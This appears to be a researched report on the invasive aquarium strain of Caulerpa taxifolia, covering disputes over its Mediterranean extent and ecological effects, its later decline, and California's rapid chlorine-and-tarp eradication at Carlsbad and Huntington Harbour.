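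*A tale of two invaders*, by Montefalcone, Morri and colleagues, cites a much higher estimate of 30,000 ha for 2002. This would mean that the area more than doubled in two years and then halved without any of the surveys recording it, so the estimate is probably wrong.

### Jaubert's survey from the air

Jean Jaubert, one of the Monaco researchers who had argued that the alga came from the Red Sea, also doubted that there was as much of it as people believed. His team started with the Bay of Menton, where the alga had been growing since at least 1989. In *Mapping of the spread of the invasive alga Caulerpa taxifolia*, Jaubert, Chisholm and colleagues compared recent images of the alga and of *Posidonia oceanica*, the main Mediterranean seagrass, with old aerial photographs of the same seabed.

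The recent images came from a spectrographic imager, which records light in many narrow bands of colour. Ducrot, Razafinantsoa and colleagues, two of whom belonged to Jaubert's team, describe its use at Menton. A small helicopter carried it over the bay in September and October 1997, when the alga was at its fullest. The sky was cloudless, the sea flat and the water clear. They set the imager to record mainly at the blue end of the spectrum, which gave the most information.

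Jaubert's team then extended the survey along the south coast of France. Their aerial survey there covered 44% of the area that others had reported as colonised down to a depth of 20 m, and divers checked the maps. The team concluded in 2003 that earlier work had overestimated the alga's cover by a factor of at least ten. They also found that the alga had not substantially reduced the cover of *Posidonia*, and that it had probably expanded exponentially only near sewage outfalls and storm drains.

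Much of the disagreement about area comes from comparing different quantities. The 13,000 ha figure was the total of affected and concerned areas, which the 1999 standard had already distinguished from the area the alga actually covered. If the alga covered a tenth of a site's affected area, both sides' figures for that site could be correct. Jaubert's team therefore mainly corrected how people read the maps.

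The correction was still needed, because even specialists were careless about the distinction between the area where the alga grew and the area it covered. De Vaugelas and colleagues themselves wrote that it had spread "to cover more than 1 ha" at Monaco by 1990, and newspapers had no reason to suspect that a mapped hectare might be mostly bare.

The aerial survey covered depths only down to 20 m, but the alga grew as deep as 50 m and formed a thick carpet off Monaco down to 35 m. The survey would probably also have missed small colonies, and runners beneath seagrass leaves. Small colonies add little to the covered area, but they matter for removing the alga or predicting where it will spread. Maps of affected area can be slow to show a decline, because a zone can lose nine-tenths of its alga and stay the same size on the map as long as divers find a few plants at its edges.

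A third measurement comes from diving surveys in Liguria between 2001 and 2008. Two divers swam along each survey line and separately estimated the percentage of seabed under the alga every 5 m. Montefalcone and colleagues found that the alga covered an average of 24% of the seabed where it occurred. They placed most of the lines over seagrass meadows, whose damaged parts favour the alga, so the average for the whole affected area was probably lower. This result is closer to Jaubert's estimate than to the unbroken carpet described in press reports.

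### Seagrass

Biologists worried most about the seagrass *Posidonia*, whose meadows shelter and feed many species. NEMESIS's *Caulerpa taxifolia (invasive genotype)*, an entry in a Smithsonian database of introduced marine species, reviews the evidence. Early studies reported that *Posidonia* in invaded meadows had fewer and thinner leaves, with signs of dying tissue. A 2009 study by Pergent and colleagues found that the alga grew faster among *Posidonia* but could not outgrow it. Molenaar and colleagues reported the same year that invaded seagrass sent its shoots upwards instead of sideways. This limits its recovery because meadows need sideways growth to close gaps.

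Counts from a cove near Nice suggest that the alga had a modest effect on seagrass density. Six years after divers first saw it there, invaded patches averaged 584 *Posidonia* shoots per square metre, compared with 667 in nearby patches without it. That is about an eighth fewer, but the invaded patches were still dense meadow.

The alga may not have caused even this difference. Glasby, who had worked with Creese on the Australian infestations, asked in the title of a 2013 paper whether the alga was a "killer or opportunistic weed". NEMESIS cites his paper and Italian work for the finding that the alga was most likely to invade meadows that were already degraded and had patches of bare seabed. If the alga mostly fills gaps, invaded patches would have had fewer shoots before it arrived, and anyone comparing them with neighbouring patches would attribute to the alga damage that had other causes,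 such as anchors or sewage.

Measurements from before the invasion can separate the two explanations. Jaubert's team used old aerial photographs, and the comparison favoured gap-filling. But these photographs show only where there is seagrass, and because *Posidonia* grows slowly, a meadow could keep its outline for years while its leaves shortened and it stopped spreading. The studies together make it fairly unlikely that the alga was replacing healthy *Posidonia* on a large scale. They support the smaller claim that it took over damaged patches and made them less likely to recover.

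There is less evidence on *Cymodocea nodosa*, a smaller seagrass that early reports said the alga was replacing. The later work on gap-filling dealt mainly with *Posidonia*.

### Seaweeds, animals and fishing

The effect on other seaweeds seems to have been stronger. Divers at Cap Martin collected everything growing in 400 cm² squares of sunlit limestone, at depths of 6 and 10 m, five times between March and December 1992. Where the alga had taken over, the number of other seaweed species had fallen drastically, and a uniform stand had replaced a mixed growth of different heights. The samples were small and few, and they came from one of the most heavily invaded places in the Mediterranean. Most of the affected area had no such dense carpet of the alga, so it may not have suffered the same losses.

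Shading and crowding probably explain part of this effect, and the alga's chemicals may explain some of the rest. In the laboratory, extracts of the alga slowed the growth of a brown and a red seaweed. Its main toxin, caulerpenyne, poisoned sea urchin embryos. Adult urchins ate much less of the alga than of native seaweeds, and those that ate it lost spines and had trouble turning themselves upright. Tests on human skin and bone marrow cells suggested it posed very little danger to people.

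The best numbers on small animals come from the cove near Nice. Between November 1998 and September 1999, divers took 36 cores of seabed there, half from invaded seagrass and half from clean seagrass, all within an area of about 100 by 100 m. They counted 10,452 animals. The invaded patches averaged 1,742 animals per square metre, about 40% fewer than the 2,886 in the clean ones.

Hermit crabs, small crustaceans, snails, bivalves and sea urchins were scarcer among the alga. Brittle stars were more common, probably because the alga traps silt and many brittle stars feed on debris in mud. The numbers of bristle worms did not differ significantly. Nobody had counted the animals before the alga arrived, so the problem of degraded patches applies here too, though the patches lay close together in what had been a uniform meadow. The team sorted the animals into broad groups, so the counts can't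 show whether any species disappeared. An earlier study of animals on rock found fewer amphipods and molluscs but, according to NEMESIS, no great change in the number of species.

Studies of fish gave mixed results. In 1998, Relini and colleagues reported about as many species in a bed of the alga as in a bed of *Cymodocea*, but fewer fish. Three years later, using commercial fishing gear, they found more species and more fish among the alga than in seagrass. But some of the fish that fishers most wanted, including common pandora, red porgy and sand sole, were scarce there, so a larger catch can be worth less. Red mullet, which feed by digging in the seabed, found less food where the alga formed a dense mat. Three species of wrasse more often took on green colouring, which may be harmless camouflage.

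Fishers also complained that loose fronds clogged their nets, and the uniform green meadows made diving dull for tourists. Neither problem led to an estimate of its financial cost, so the economic case against the alga was always weaker than the ecological one.

### The decline

At the end of 2000, the scientists who compiled the maps saw no reason to expect the spread to slow, since large regions next to the invaded ones looked suitable for the alga. The monitoring programme for 2002 seemed to confirm this. Meinesz, Javel and colleagues (2003) reported that the alga was spreading fast and that its relative *Caulerpa cylindracea*, then known as a variety of *Caulerpa racemosa*, was spreading even faster.

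Barcelo and colleagues report that the spread clearly slowed soon afterwards, between 2003 and 2005, as colonies became less dense and some disappeared. Meinesz's group found that the alga reached its greatest extent between Monaco and Toulon in 2007. By 2009, many colonies there were declining and no new ones had established. Both sets of dates can be right, because colonies can thin out for several years before their mapped extent shrinks. Surveys also found the alga retreating in the Balearic Islands, Croatia, southern Italy and Tunisia.

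Montefalcone and colleagues give the most detailed account, covering 30 years along the 300 km coast of Liguria. They collected reports from 23 stretches of coast and added up the affected area in four periods. The alga first appeared at Sanremo, Imperia and Diano Marina, where it affected less than 200 ha at each. It peaked at about 8,600 ha in the period from 1994 to 2000. In the last period, from 2009 to 2013, no more than 150 ha remained, all of it between Ventimiglia and Imperia. On average the area grew by 63% a year up to the peak, then shrank by 19% a year and later by 35% a year. (The formula printed in the paper would not produce these rates, but they fit its hectare figures when read as yearly changes.)

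The hectare figures are rough. Where a report gave only a size class, the team counted the site as 20, 200 or 2,000 ha, so one or two sites in the top class could change the total substantially. Diving surveys measured the decline independently of these classes. In the areas where the alga had occurred, its average cover fell from 24% in 2001–2008 to 3% in 2009–2013.

### A relative that spread further

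Over the same years, *C. cylindracea* spread the way biologists had feared *C. taxifolia* would. It comes from south-western Australia, and observers first saw it in the Mediterranean off Libya in 1990. It reached Genoa in 1996. By the last period of the Ligurian study it affected about 12,500 ha, roughly one and a half times the peak for *C. taxifolia*. This total is again approximate, because at least 10,000 of those hectares come from five stretches of coast in the top size class, but the area clearly increased. Average cover on the survey lines also rose, from 23% to 30%. Along the French coast, the affected area rose by 350% in six years.

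*C. cylindracea* has several advantages over the aquarium strain. It tolerates cold well, grows from the shoreline down to 90 m and settles on every kind of seabed. It also reproduces sexually as well as from fragments. Montefalcone and colleagues think eradication therefore cannot contain it, because clearing the visible plants would not stop new ones from arriving. Experiments have shown that it harms native seabed communities, and its layered mats can bury them.

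Yet *C. cylindracea* drew much less attention. Regular surveys tracked *C. taxifolia* from 1984 to 2000, while most maps of *C. cylindracea* showed only where it occurred, and nobody has made a precise estimate of its total area in the Mediterranean. Biologists at first took it for a natural migrant from the Red Sea, which may have made it seem less of a scandal than an alga growing beneath a famous museum. *C. taxifolia* was also already the "killer alga" of the headlines by the time *C. cylindracea* reached Genoa in 1996. The concern each species attracted was a poor guide to how far it would spread.

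### Possible causes

The causes of the decline are unclear, and low winter temperatures alone don't account for it, according to NEMESIS, which draws on the 2010 survey. Cold is still the most obvious explanation, since the alga declined most in the northern, coldest parts of the Mediterranean. Meinesz's group suggested that large yearly swings in sea temperature had weakened it. But the aquarium strain had survived seven successive winters at Monaco before 1991, and it later declined in the warmer waters of Tunisia and the Balearics too. The warming of the Mediterranean should, if anything, have helped a tropical species. Cold may have worsened the losses in Liguria without starting them.

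Competition from *C. cylindracea* fits the timing of the decline better. It spread into western Liguria as *C. taxifolia* was retreating. By 2005 it was the more abundant of the two around Gallinara Island, although it had arrived later. Experiments suggest that it has the advantage where the two meet. But Montefalcone and colleagues found no evidence that it was actively pushing *C. taxifolia* out. It may simply have moved into space that *C. taxifolia* had left.

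The alga may also have run short of suitable seabed. If it did best near sewage outfalls and on dead seagrass, it would have spread quickly between such places and then slowed once it had filled most of them. In Liguria it survives today mainly in such places, near large marinas and sewage systems. A shortage of suitable seabed could explain why the alga stopped spreading, but not why it then disappeared from sites it already held.

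Deliberate removal can explain only a tiny part of the decline. Teams eradicated small stands at Varazze and Chiavari in Liguria, and volunteers kept the alga under control at Port-Cros for two decades. Barcelo and colleagues say that such campaigns are feasible only for areas of up to a few hundred square metres. Grazing did not cause the decline either. Two native sea slugs feed on the alga, but they are few and slow, and one of them helps it reproduce by tearing it into many pieces.

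Parasites or disease could in principle have severely damaged a single clone in many places at once. Montefalcone and colleagues mention parasites only in a general list of reasons why invasive populations fluctuate, and report no evidence of them in this alga.

The remaining idea is that *Caulerpa* populations naturally rise and fall. The native *C. prolifera* expanded in the Mediterranean between 1920 and 1960, declined until 1980 and then expanded again until 2006. Boudouresque and Verlaque distinguish two patterns that an invasive species can follow after its first expansion. In "boom and bust" it collapses to a low level, while in "natural fluctuation" it persists with ups and downs. Montefalcone and colleagues classify the Ligurian decline as boom and bust. Barcelo and colleagues, who had seen the alga growing back in places, favour natural fluctuation. Both terms describe how the alga's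 abundance changes over time without explaining the cause.

The best guess is that the alga filled the places that suited it, then lost ground to temperature swings and perhaps to its relative. None of the studies tested these causes against one another.

### What remains of it

The alga rarely disappeared completely. Since 2011 it has been growing back at some sites in Monaco and France. Barcelo and colleagues reported in 2016 that it occupied several tens of hectares at a busy anchorage near Ramatuelle, on the coast opposite Port-Cros. In 2015, divers at Porquerolles, the next large island, found a little over a hectare of the alga off a popular beach and dozens of new cuttings in a neighbouring zone where the park bans fishing. The park had already stopped treating two other valued sites on the island because the alga was advancing and state funding was shrinking.

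Port-Cros itself did better, though its divers' experience shows the risk of declaring success too soon. In October 2009 they covered the largest remaining patch, at Port-Man, with a sheet soaked in copper sulphate, then cut out the alga along with about 10 cm of the seabed. They removed some regrowth a year later. Three searches in 2011 and June 2012 found nothing. In October 2012 the divers found about ten new shoots, between a few millimetres and a few centimetres long, on the exact spot they had treated.

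Barcelo and colleagues think that root-like holdfasts survived deeper than the copper or the cutting reached, and took two years or more to grow back to the surface. They now recommend returning to every cleared site for at least two to four years. Divers treated the new shoots, and annual searches up to October 2015 found no more of the alga around the island.

No one knows whether the regrowth elsewhere marks a general recovery or was limited to the few places where people were still looking. No survey has covered the whole French Mediterranean coast since 2009, and by 2016 the monitoring programme had no dedicated funding.

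Recent news of *Caulerpa taxifolia* in France concerns a different variety from the aquarium strain. In *Caulerpa taxifolia var. distichophylla (Sonder) Verlaque, Huisman & Procaccini*, Meinesz and Meinesz (2026) report finding this variety in the bay of Villefranche, between Nice and Monaco, in June 2025. It is native to Western Australia and has been spreading through the Mediterranean since it was first recorded there, in Syria in 2003. Its arrival is not evidence either way about whether the aquarium strain is recovering.

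### Was the original alarm justified?

The alarm included a forecast of spread that proved far too high. According to Montefalcone and colleagues, scientists in 1995 expected the alga to spread by a factor of six each year. They had some grounds for this, because the known area had grown more than tenfold in 1992. But sixfold annual growth from the 400 ha of late 1992 would have produced about 3 million ha by the end of 1997, when the mapped area was 4,600 ha. The actual average growth was about 63% a year, the same as in Liguria. The forecasters had taken a rate from the first years, when new patches were small and divers were still finding old ones, and applied it to a much larger invasion.

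The forecast of harm was more accurate, at least locally. Where the alga formed a dense carpet, seaweed diversity fell and small animals became scarcer. But it did not replace the *Posidonia* meadows, and Montefalcone and colleagues conclude that the risk to the main native species was much lower than predicted. The headlines about a "killer alga" were exaggerated, and so was the museum's suggestion that the alga was beneficial, although fish did shelter in it.

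The decline also weakens the case for the large campaign that scientists were requesting in the later 1990s. France would have spent heavily on clearing seabed that the alga was going to leave anyway within about ten years, using pumps that could treat only a few square metres at a time. The officials who refused could not have known that the alga would decline, and they gave other reasons, but their refusal probably did less harm than Meinesz feared.

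The later decline does not show that waiting was sensible in 1984. The museum's staff expected winter to kill the alga, but it declined only after about twenty years, and then incompletely. In the meantime it spread to seven Mediterranean countries. Nobody could tell at the time whether it would collapse, as it later did in Liguria, or keep spreading like *C. cylindracea*. Clearing one square metre and filtering the museum's waste water would have been cheap in either case.

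## Why could California begin treatment 17 days after discovery?

The patch that divers found at Carlsbad in June 2000 was far larger than the one-square-metre patch at Monaco in 1984, but treatment began 17 days later. American scientists and officials had already decided that the strain was dangerous, and a state official found emergency money to kill it. They were also lucky in where the alga turned up and who saw it first.

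### From 12 to 29 June 2000

On 12 June, divers from Merkel & Associates, a marine biology firm, were surveying eelgrass, a native seagrass, in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, about 50 km north of San Diego. A power company that took cooling water from the lagoon had hired the firm to replant eelgrass to compensate for dredging. The divers found a mat of unfamiliar seaweed about 35 cm high. It had overrun and killed a patch of eelgrass roughly 9 by 18 m, Raloff reported that July in the Science News article *Ultimate Sea Weed Loose in America*.

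One diver took a piece to Rachel Woodfield, a biologist at the firm who described herself to Wong as "the algae person in the office" (*Invasive European algae threatens Pacific Coast*, 2000). Woodfield knew what had happened in the Mediterranean and sent a specimen to Paul Silva, a seaweed taxonomist at Berkeley, who recognised it at a glance. The firm also told the state's agriculture department, whose pest detection staff called specialists in aquatic invaders. According to Anderson, these steps took one to three days.

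| Date in 2000 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Divers find the alga |
| By 15 June | Specimens go to specialists, and the firm alerts the state |
| 15 and 18 June | Agencies meet, confirm the species and agree to eradicate it |
| By about 19 June | Woodfield's firm begins testing herbicides on samples |
| By about 26 June | The agencies and local parties form the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team (SCCAT) |
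| 29 June | Treatment of the largest colonies begins |
| July | A second infestation comes to light at Huntington Harbour, in Orange County |

Most of these dates come from Anderson's history of the campaign. The rest come from his earlier paper in the *International Caulerpa taxifolia Conference Proceedings* (Williams and Grosholz, eds., 2002).

The 17 days cover only the time from discovery to the first treatments. In Raloff's mid-July article, Woodfield said that full-scale work might begin "within a few weeks". Susan Williams, a marine scientist at the University of California, Davis (not the editor of the proceedings), wrote that the first treatment of all the known patches took more than six months. One reason is that divers kept finding more patches. Raloff reported ten, and *Death for the killer seaweed*, a later Science News report, mentioned several dozen. By a strict definition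 of effective action, California's response delay was about half a year, still very short by Mediterranean standards.

The 17 days also don't include the time before the seaweed was discovered. At the growth rates measured at Cap Martin, the large patch at Carlsbad had probably been growing for a year or more before anyone saw it.

The agencies acted before they had genetic proof. Silva had identified the plant by eye, and on 4 August Wong wrote that the genetic studies were still unfinished. The federal ban covered only the Mediterranean strain, so the agencies could not yet fully confirm their legal basis for acting. If the plant had turned out to be the harmless tropical form, they would have wasted some money and killed some eelgrass.

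### What was already in place

In 1998, more than 100 scientists petitioned the federal government to ban the aquarium strain. Andrew Cohen of the San Francisco Estuary Institute drafted the petition after hearing about the damage in the Mediterranean. Federal law allowed the import of any organism not on a "dirty list", and the scientists also proposed switching to a "clean list" of the only species that could be imported. They didn't get the clean list, but regulators added the strain to the federal noxious weed list in 1999, after what Raloff calls a record three months.

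The Aquatic Nuisance Species Task Force, a federal body, also reviewed the threat in 1998 and commissioned a prevention plan. A draft of the plan went online one day after the Carlsbad find was announced.

The 1999 listing was a weak way to keep the alga out. It banned imports and transport between states, but Californians could still legally buy, sell and keep the alga within the state. Regulators had rejected a suggestion to list the whole genus, saying this would restrict trade too much. Between November 2000 and August 2001, Frisch and Murray of California State University, Fullerton, visited 50 saltwater aquarium shops in southern California and found what they identified as the Mediterranean form on sale in a tenth of them. The Carlsbad plants probably came from a home aquarium, perhaps one stocked before the ban.

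The listing was much more useful once the alga had arrived. Susan Williams says it gave the government its rationale for acting immediately. It put the US Department of Agriculture in charge, and the department passed its local authority to the state's agriculture department. Both departments had experience killing weeds. Nobody had to establish in June 2000 that the alga was harmful enough to justify action, a question scientists at the Heraklion workshop were still arguing about in 1998.

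The English publication of Meinesz's *Killer Algae* in 1999 was also well timed. Eric Muñoz, a city planner who was Carlsbad's liaison with SCCAT, describes the book's influence in the San Diego Reader's *The rush to kill Caulerpa in south San Diego*. He says the Californians learned from Meinesz and other foreign scientists to avoid handling the alga and to respond quickly. The book was a partisan account of the French failure, but its practical advice did not depend on who was to blame.

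Some of the Californians also knew how to run an eradication. The state had been removing *Hydrilla verticillata*, a freshwater weed, from canals and lakes for about two decades. Those infestations were much larger than the one at Carlsbad, and the experience led Anderson and his colleagues to think eradication was possible if they acted at once and kept going. The comparison was imperfect, because nobody in the United States had ever eradicated a marine alga.

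Anderson estimates that existing awareness of the threat saved "weeks to months". This is one participant's guess, but it is plausible because California was not quick to deal with invasive species in general. Northern pike, a predatory fish, turned up in the state's Lake Davis in the early 1990s. The California Department of Fish and Game poisoned the lake in 1997, which led to public anger, lawsuits and more than $9 million in settlements. A group that included local people formed only in 1999, nearly four years after the department's scientists clearly understood the threat, and the pike were still there when Anderson wrote.

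### How much was luck?

The divers who found the alga already had their equipment at the lagoon, and their firm could start treating it without anyone having to find a contractor. The site also helped, because the patches lay in a sheltered inner basin almost a mile from the open sea. Cohen told Raloff that "almost everything is breaking our way", and he told Wong that the chances of eradication were good only because the circumstances were so special.

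The divers' presence was only partly luck, however. Federal law protects eelgrass, and they were there to check on eelgrass that the power company had paid to replant. It was lucky that they were working in this particular lagoon, but they recognised a foreign plant and knew whom to call because they were trained. At Cap Martin, by contrast, word from recreational divers had taken three years to reach biologists.

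### Treating a seaweed as an oil spill

Nobody had set money aside for an outbreak. The San Diego Regional Water Quality Control Board is the state agency that regulates pollution in local waters. One of its environmental specialists (apparently Greig Peters, whom Anderson thanks by that title) persuaded the board to treat the invasion like an oil spill. That made it eligible for an emergency fund for "clean up and abatement", which provided US$100,000 almost immediately. Cabrillo Power, which ran the power plant, brought the start-up money to about $200,000. Wong reports that the company paid in the hope that the federal government would reimburse it.

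The same decision sped up the permits, some of which the board could issue itself. Chlorine was harder to get approved, because the only product federal regulators had approved for killing marine algae was antifouling paint for boats. SCCAT needed special permission from the state's pesticide regulator, which gave the request high priority and granted it as a research authorisation, although the aim was eradication.

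There was a serious argument for calling the alga a pollutant. According to the California Water Boards' *Eradication of Destructive, Invasive, Non-native Seaweed Announced*, it had probably entered the water as waste when somebody emptied an aquarium. It could also do damage as severe and lasting as a chemical's. Anderson adds that, unlike a chemical, a living pollutant multiplies and can travel to other sites on boats. That difference strengthens the case for emergency action.

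The usual federal procedure for polluted water is to list it as "impaired" and then calculate a total maximum daily load, the amount of the pollutant it can receive and still meet its standards. This can take years, and it makes little sense for a plant that produces more of itself. Neither of the infested Californian sites ever got onto the list, because many people still resisted the idea that an organism could be a pollutant. The Water Boards believe that if SCCAT had waited for a listing, the eradication might never have begun. SCCAT didn't have to wait because one regional board could release money from the emergency fund without settling whether an organism could be a pollutant.

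The second infestation, in Huntington Harbour, gives a rough idea of how much the money mattered. Press coverage of the first find led to its discovery, according to Woodfield's *Noxious Seaweed Found in Southern California Coastal Waters*, and it lay in the territory of a different water board, Santa Ana. About two months after the Carlsbad find, scientists were still waiting for funding approval to treat it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Algae attack averted* (2000). They already had a method and a team by then, so the lack of money alone may have held them up.

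The evidence for this is weak. The newspaper item is a few lines long and wrongly says that scientists had already "yanked" the alga from the lagoon at Carlsbad. Anderson's timeline dates the first treatments at Huntington Harbour to July. The Santa Ana board also eventually provided emergency funds.

### A team without powers or a budget

SCCAT had no legal authority and no money of its own. Its steering committee had members from five agencies: the San Diego and Santa Ana water boards, the state's Department of Fish and Game, the National Marine Fisheries Service, and the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture. Separate committees dealt with technical questions and public education. The team met monthly at first, then every two months. Funders paid the contractor directly or sent the money through the Agua Hedionda Lagoon Foundation, a local non-profit.

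The team relied on each member's own powers. Fish and Game could restrict access to the site, the fisheries service helped with coastal permits, and the city of Carlsbad enforced the boating rules. Agriculture scientists helped assess which chemicals would work. The 1999 listing had put the agriculture agencies in the lead, but the first money and many of the permits came from the San Diego water board, which eventually took over as chair.

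*Eradication Program at Agua Hedionda Lagoon* lists the power company and Merkel & Associates as members of the team that directed the work. Merkel was also the contractor doing that work. This made communication quick, but it also gave a paid contractor a say in how long the work should continue. Some independent checking was therefore necessary, and government scientists later tested samples from the treated seabed.

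In his 2002 paper, Anderson called the lack of a lead agency with authority to act quickly the "one major weakness" in responses to invasive species. In a later history, he wrote that SCCAT had succeeded in spite of that lack, and perhaps because of it, since its members had to be flexible. The earlier view is easier to defend, because SCCAT depended on a few officials who were willing to stretch the rules, and such people might not hold the right posts during another outbreak. The team has at least lasted, and the California Department of Fish and Wildlife lists it among the groups dealing with a related alga found in San Diego Bay in 2023.

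### Bargaining over the lagoon

Most of the recreation at Agua Hedionda was in the inner basin, where the alga was growing. People fished, paddled and water-skied there, and a business rented out jet skis. The San Diego Reader describes the lagoon as one of the birthplaces of wakeboarding. Wakes from fast boats could tear the alga and scatter the pieces, and the boats also endangered divers.

Officials closed the infested areas at once, and Raloff reported in July that the state had shut down recreational traffic. It was unclear who had the right to do this, so SCCAT's members had to work out who owned the lagoon and which agency could restrict boating. Negotiations over the jet-ski business were particularly long, because it depended on the activity most likely to spread the alga. Members also discussed fishing and unpowered boats with lagoon users, and held public workshops with the lagoon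 foundation and shoreline property owners.

Some proposals would have closed the whole inner lagoon, and they caused much argument. By early 2002, after a series of meetings, the parties had agreed on modified rules, but Anderson warned that full closure might still be necessary. He later thought SCCAT should have held public workshops earlier.

Muñoz remembers two Navy officers at a city workshop who worried that if the alga escaped, ships in harbours from Los Angeles to San Diego might need to be cleaned and the coastal economy might shut down. This was speculation, but it suggested how much others might lose if the lagoon's users refused to give anything up.

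Officials closed the infested areas first and negotiated afterwards. This helped SCCAT act quickly, because treatment could begin while the argument about access continued. The burden fell on the lagoon's users, who had little say in the first restrictions.

### Scientists who wanted to study it first

Specialists also disagreed about whether to kill the alga immediately. At the early meetings, people asked whether eradication was possible, whether they should research it first, and whether the alga was already growing unseen off the open coast. Some seaweed biologists wanted to study the alga where it was. Others doubted that eradication could work, because there was no record of anyone eradicating this species.

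*Nature* covered the dispute in two news stories by Dalton, "Researchers criticize response to killer algae" (2000) and "Action urged to combat killer algae" (2001). Anderson complained that such coverage was highly selective and focused on controversy instead of SCCAT's progress, but he accepted that the scientists' questions were legitimate and important.

Susan Williams made the most detailed case for research in her conference paper. She wrote that the agriculture agencies believed research had no place in an eradication because it might interfere with the work, compete for money, and lead the public to think an invasion could not be very serious if there was time to study it. She saw no compelling reason to rule out field experiments, since the first round of treatment had taken more than six months.

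She also thought the evidence of harm from Europe might not be strong enough for an American court. One widely cited study had found fewer young fish at an invaded site than at a site without the alga. But the uninvaded site was a marine reserve where nobody could fish, so fishing might have caused the difference. Studying the alga only in Europe would not be enough either, because invasive species often behave differently in a new place.

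Williams wanted SCCAT to find out how much chlorine would kill the alga in the field, what else the treatment killed, and where the alga might spread next. She did not oppose the campaign, and according to California Sea Grant, she wrote the scientific justification for the state's later ban on the alga and some of its relatives.

Her argument is convincing for measurements that divers could have made just before covering each patch, but weaker for experiments that would have required leaving patches alive, since any live patch could have released fragments into the tide. She was right that SCCAT did not know enough about its treatment. In September 2002, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that researchers had checked 16 treated patches and found living alga in one after about two years under a tarp.

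### The review panel of 2002

The Department of Fish and Game asked a panel of scientists to review the campaign immediately after an international conference on the alga in San Diego. The conference took place from 31 January to 1 February 2002, according to its proceedings. Anderson's main text dates it to January 2001, but that must be a slip, because his own timeline puts it in January 2002 and he presented results there from sediment that divers had collected in December 2001.

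Six of the panel's 11 members put the chance of eradication below 50%, while the other five put it at around 80%. They gave these estimates about 19 months after the first treatment, with much more information than the agencies had in June 2000. SCCAT had therefore committed to eradication when many experts would probably have expected it to fail.

Panel members who doubted that eradication would succeed could still have supported the attempt. The panel's 17 recommendations included maintaining the capacity to respond within 30 days of any new find, choosing a lead agency, and searching more of the Californian coast. Even a 40% chance of success could justify spending about $1.2 million a year if the alternative was an irreversible invasion. The eventual success doesn't prove that the more optimistic members judged the odds better, since outcomes with a 40% chance happen fairly often.

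### Anderson's model and the "pest alarm" drill

Anderson generalizes from the campaign, arguing that a rapid response needs people who understand the invader's biology, people who know the site and its owners, users and laws, and people who can carry out an eradication. They must work together from the start, because a seaweed expert may not know which treatments are practical, and a weed-control expert may not know how the seaweed reproduces. They also need money immediately. Anderson wanted several state and federal agencies to hold at least $500,000 each for emergencies, with agreements for sharing it.

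He preferred local teams to a complex national structure. He wrote that most existing American plans were like a design for a fire department with no station, firefighters or equipment.

As a remedy, Anderson proposed a "pest alarm" drill. Officials would choose three to five species that were likely to arrive, start a clock and act out the discovery of each one. They would test who calls whom, who has the authority to act, who owns the site, which experts are available and who speaks to the press. Afterwards they would fix the gaps, write an operations manual and set up a team that could act within days of a real discovery. He estimated the cost at about $5,000 per species.

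Such a drill would probably have exposed several of the problems at Carlsbad in advance, including the lack of an emergency fund and an approved chemical, and the uncertainty over who could restrict boats. It could not have ensured that divers would be in the right lagoon to find the seaweed. The evidence for the wider model is also limited, because Anderson took part in the campaign and supports his argument mainly with other Californian successes, such as the *Hydrilla* programme and the removal of a parasitic worm from abalone farms.

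The drill also relies on knowing which species to expect. California knew about *Caulerpa taxifolia* because it had already invaded the Mediterranean, but Monaco had no earlier invasion to learn from. Anderson answers that most of the preparation would still be useful if an unexpected species arrived. That is probably true of the funding and the contact lists, but somebody would still have to recognise the new species as a threat.

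## How was the alga killed at the two California sites, and how was its absence shown?

When SCCAT decided to eradicate the alga, nobody had a proven way to do it. The team needed a method that killed every piece without breaking any off, and a way to check whether any alga remained in a lagoon that looked empty. Killing the alga took a little over two years, and showing that it was gone took three more.

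### Methods that SCCAT rejected

Anderson recalls that within two weeks of the discovery, the team was discussing dredging, chemicals, tarps, and temporary dams that would let it drain the infested water. Divers had moderate success picking plants by hand, according to Douglas, Kooser and colleagues (2002) in *Commission Determination of Conformity with the Coastal Act*, a staff report for the state's Coastal Commission. But plants snapped where their holdfasts gripped the mud or had tangled with eelgrass roots.

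Divers also tried two suction dredges on small areas of eelgrass. One kept clogging and blowing debris back into the water, which would have spread the alga. The other was more powerful but still missed some plant material. A full dredging operation might have produced 11,000 gallons (about 42,000 litres) of water a minute, and the team would have had to filter out living fragments before returning the water to the lagoon.

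The chemicals tested on the alga in small containers included the weedkillers diquat, endothall and fluridone, a copper compound, and household bleach. Only bleach did obvious damage within a few hours, turning the alga white and then breaking down its tissue. The colour change let divers see where the bleach had worked. Bleach was also cheap and left no toxic residue, whereas copper would have left a residue that poisons invertebrates.

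### Tarps and chlorine

Bleach poured into open water would have drifted away, so the divers had to enclose each patch. They placed a frame of PVC pipe over each large colony and covered it with black PVC sheeting that extended onto some apparently clean seabed. They held down and sealed the edges with bags of gravel, then pumped in a solution of sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, through capped ports in the sheet. The sheets ranged from about 1 m² to about 500 m². They also trapped any pieces that broke off the dying plants.

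Anderson describes sheeting 20 mil (0.5 mm) thick and a stock solution of about 12%, while *Eradication Program at Agua Hedionda Lagoon* gives 35 mil (0.9 mm) and a 5% solution. The divers may have diluted the stock and used more than one kind of sheeting. They kept adding chlorine until they could still detect some under the sheet after 24 hours.

For smaller patches, and for every patch at Huntington Harbour, the divers used solid chlorine tablets 2.5 cm across, similar to swimming pool tablets. They laid several under a sheet without a frame, which required far less equipment than pumping liquid. According to the California Coastal Commission (2001), the tablets dissolved over about 30 days.

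The fronds bleached within two to seven days, but the sheets stayed in place for years, so anything that survived the chlorine also had to survive in the dark.

### How much chlorine was enough?

The first treatments began before anyone had measured the lethal dose of chlorine. Susan Williams, who had criticised the campaign's lack of research, later measured it in the laboratory with her colleague Schroeder. They exposed fragments of the Californian alga to chlorine at 10, 15, 50 and 125 parts per million (ppm). In warm water, about 70% of the fragments survived concentrations below 50 ppm, and many of the survivors were regrowing within two weeks. One fragment survived at 50 ppm and none at 125 ppm. Williams and Schroeder recommended keeping chlorine at 125 ppm for at least half an hour, both in the water and in the mud around the runners and holdfasts.

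In temperature tests, an hour or two in seawater at 72 °C killed every fragment but one. After four months at 7 to 11 °C, even fragments that had not been chlorinated could not regrow, and three months back in warm water did not revive them. The alga would therefore probably not have survived off the open coast of northern California, where the water is about that cold. The lagoon at Carlsbad was warmer, with a winter minimum of 13.5 °C in 2002–03.

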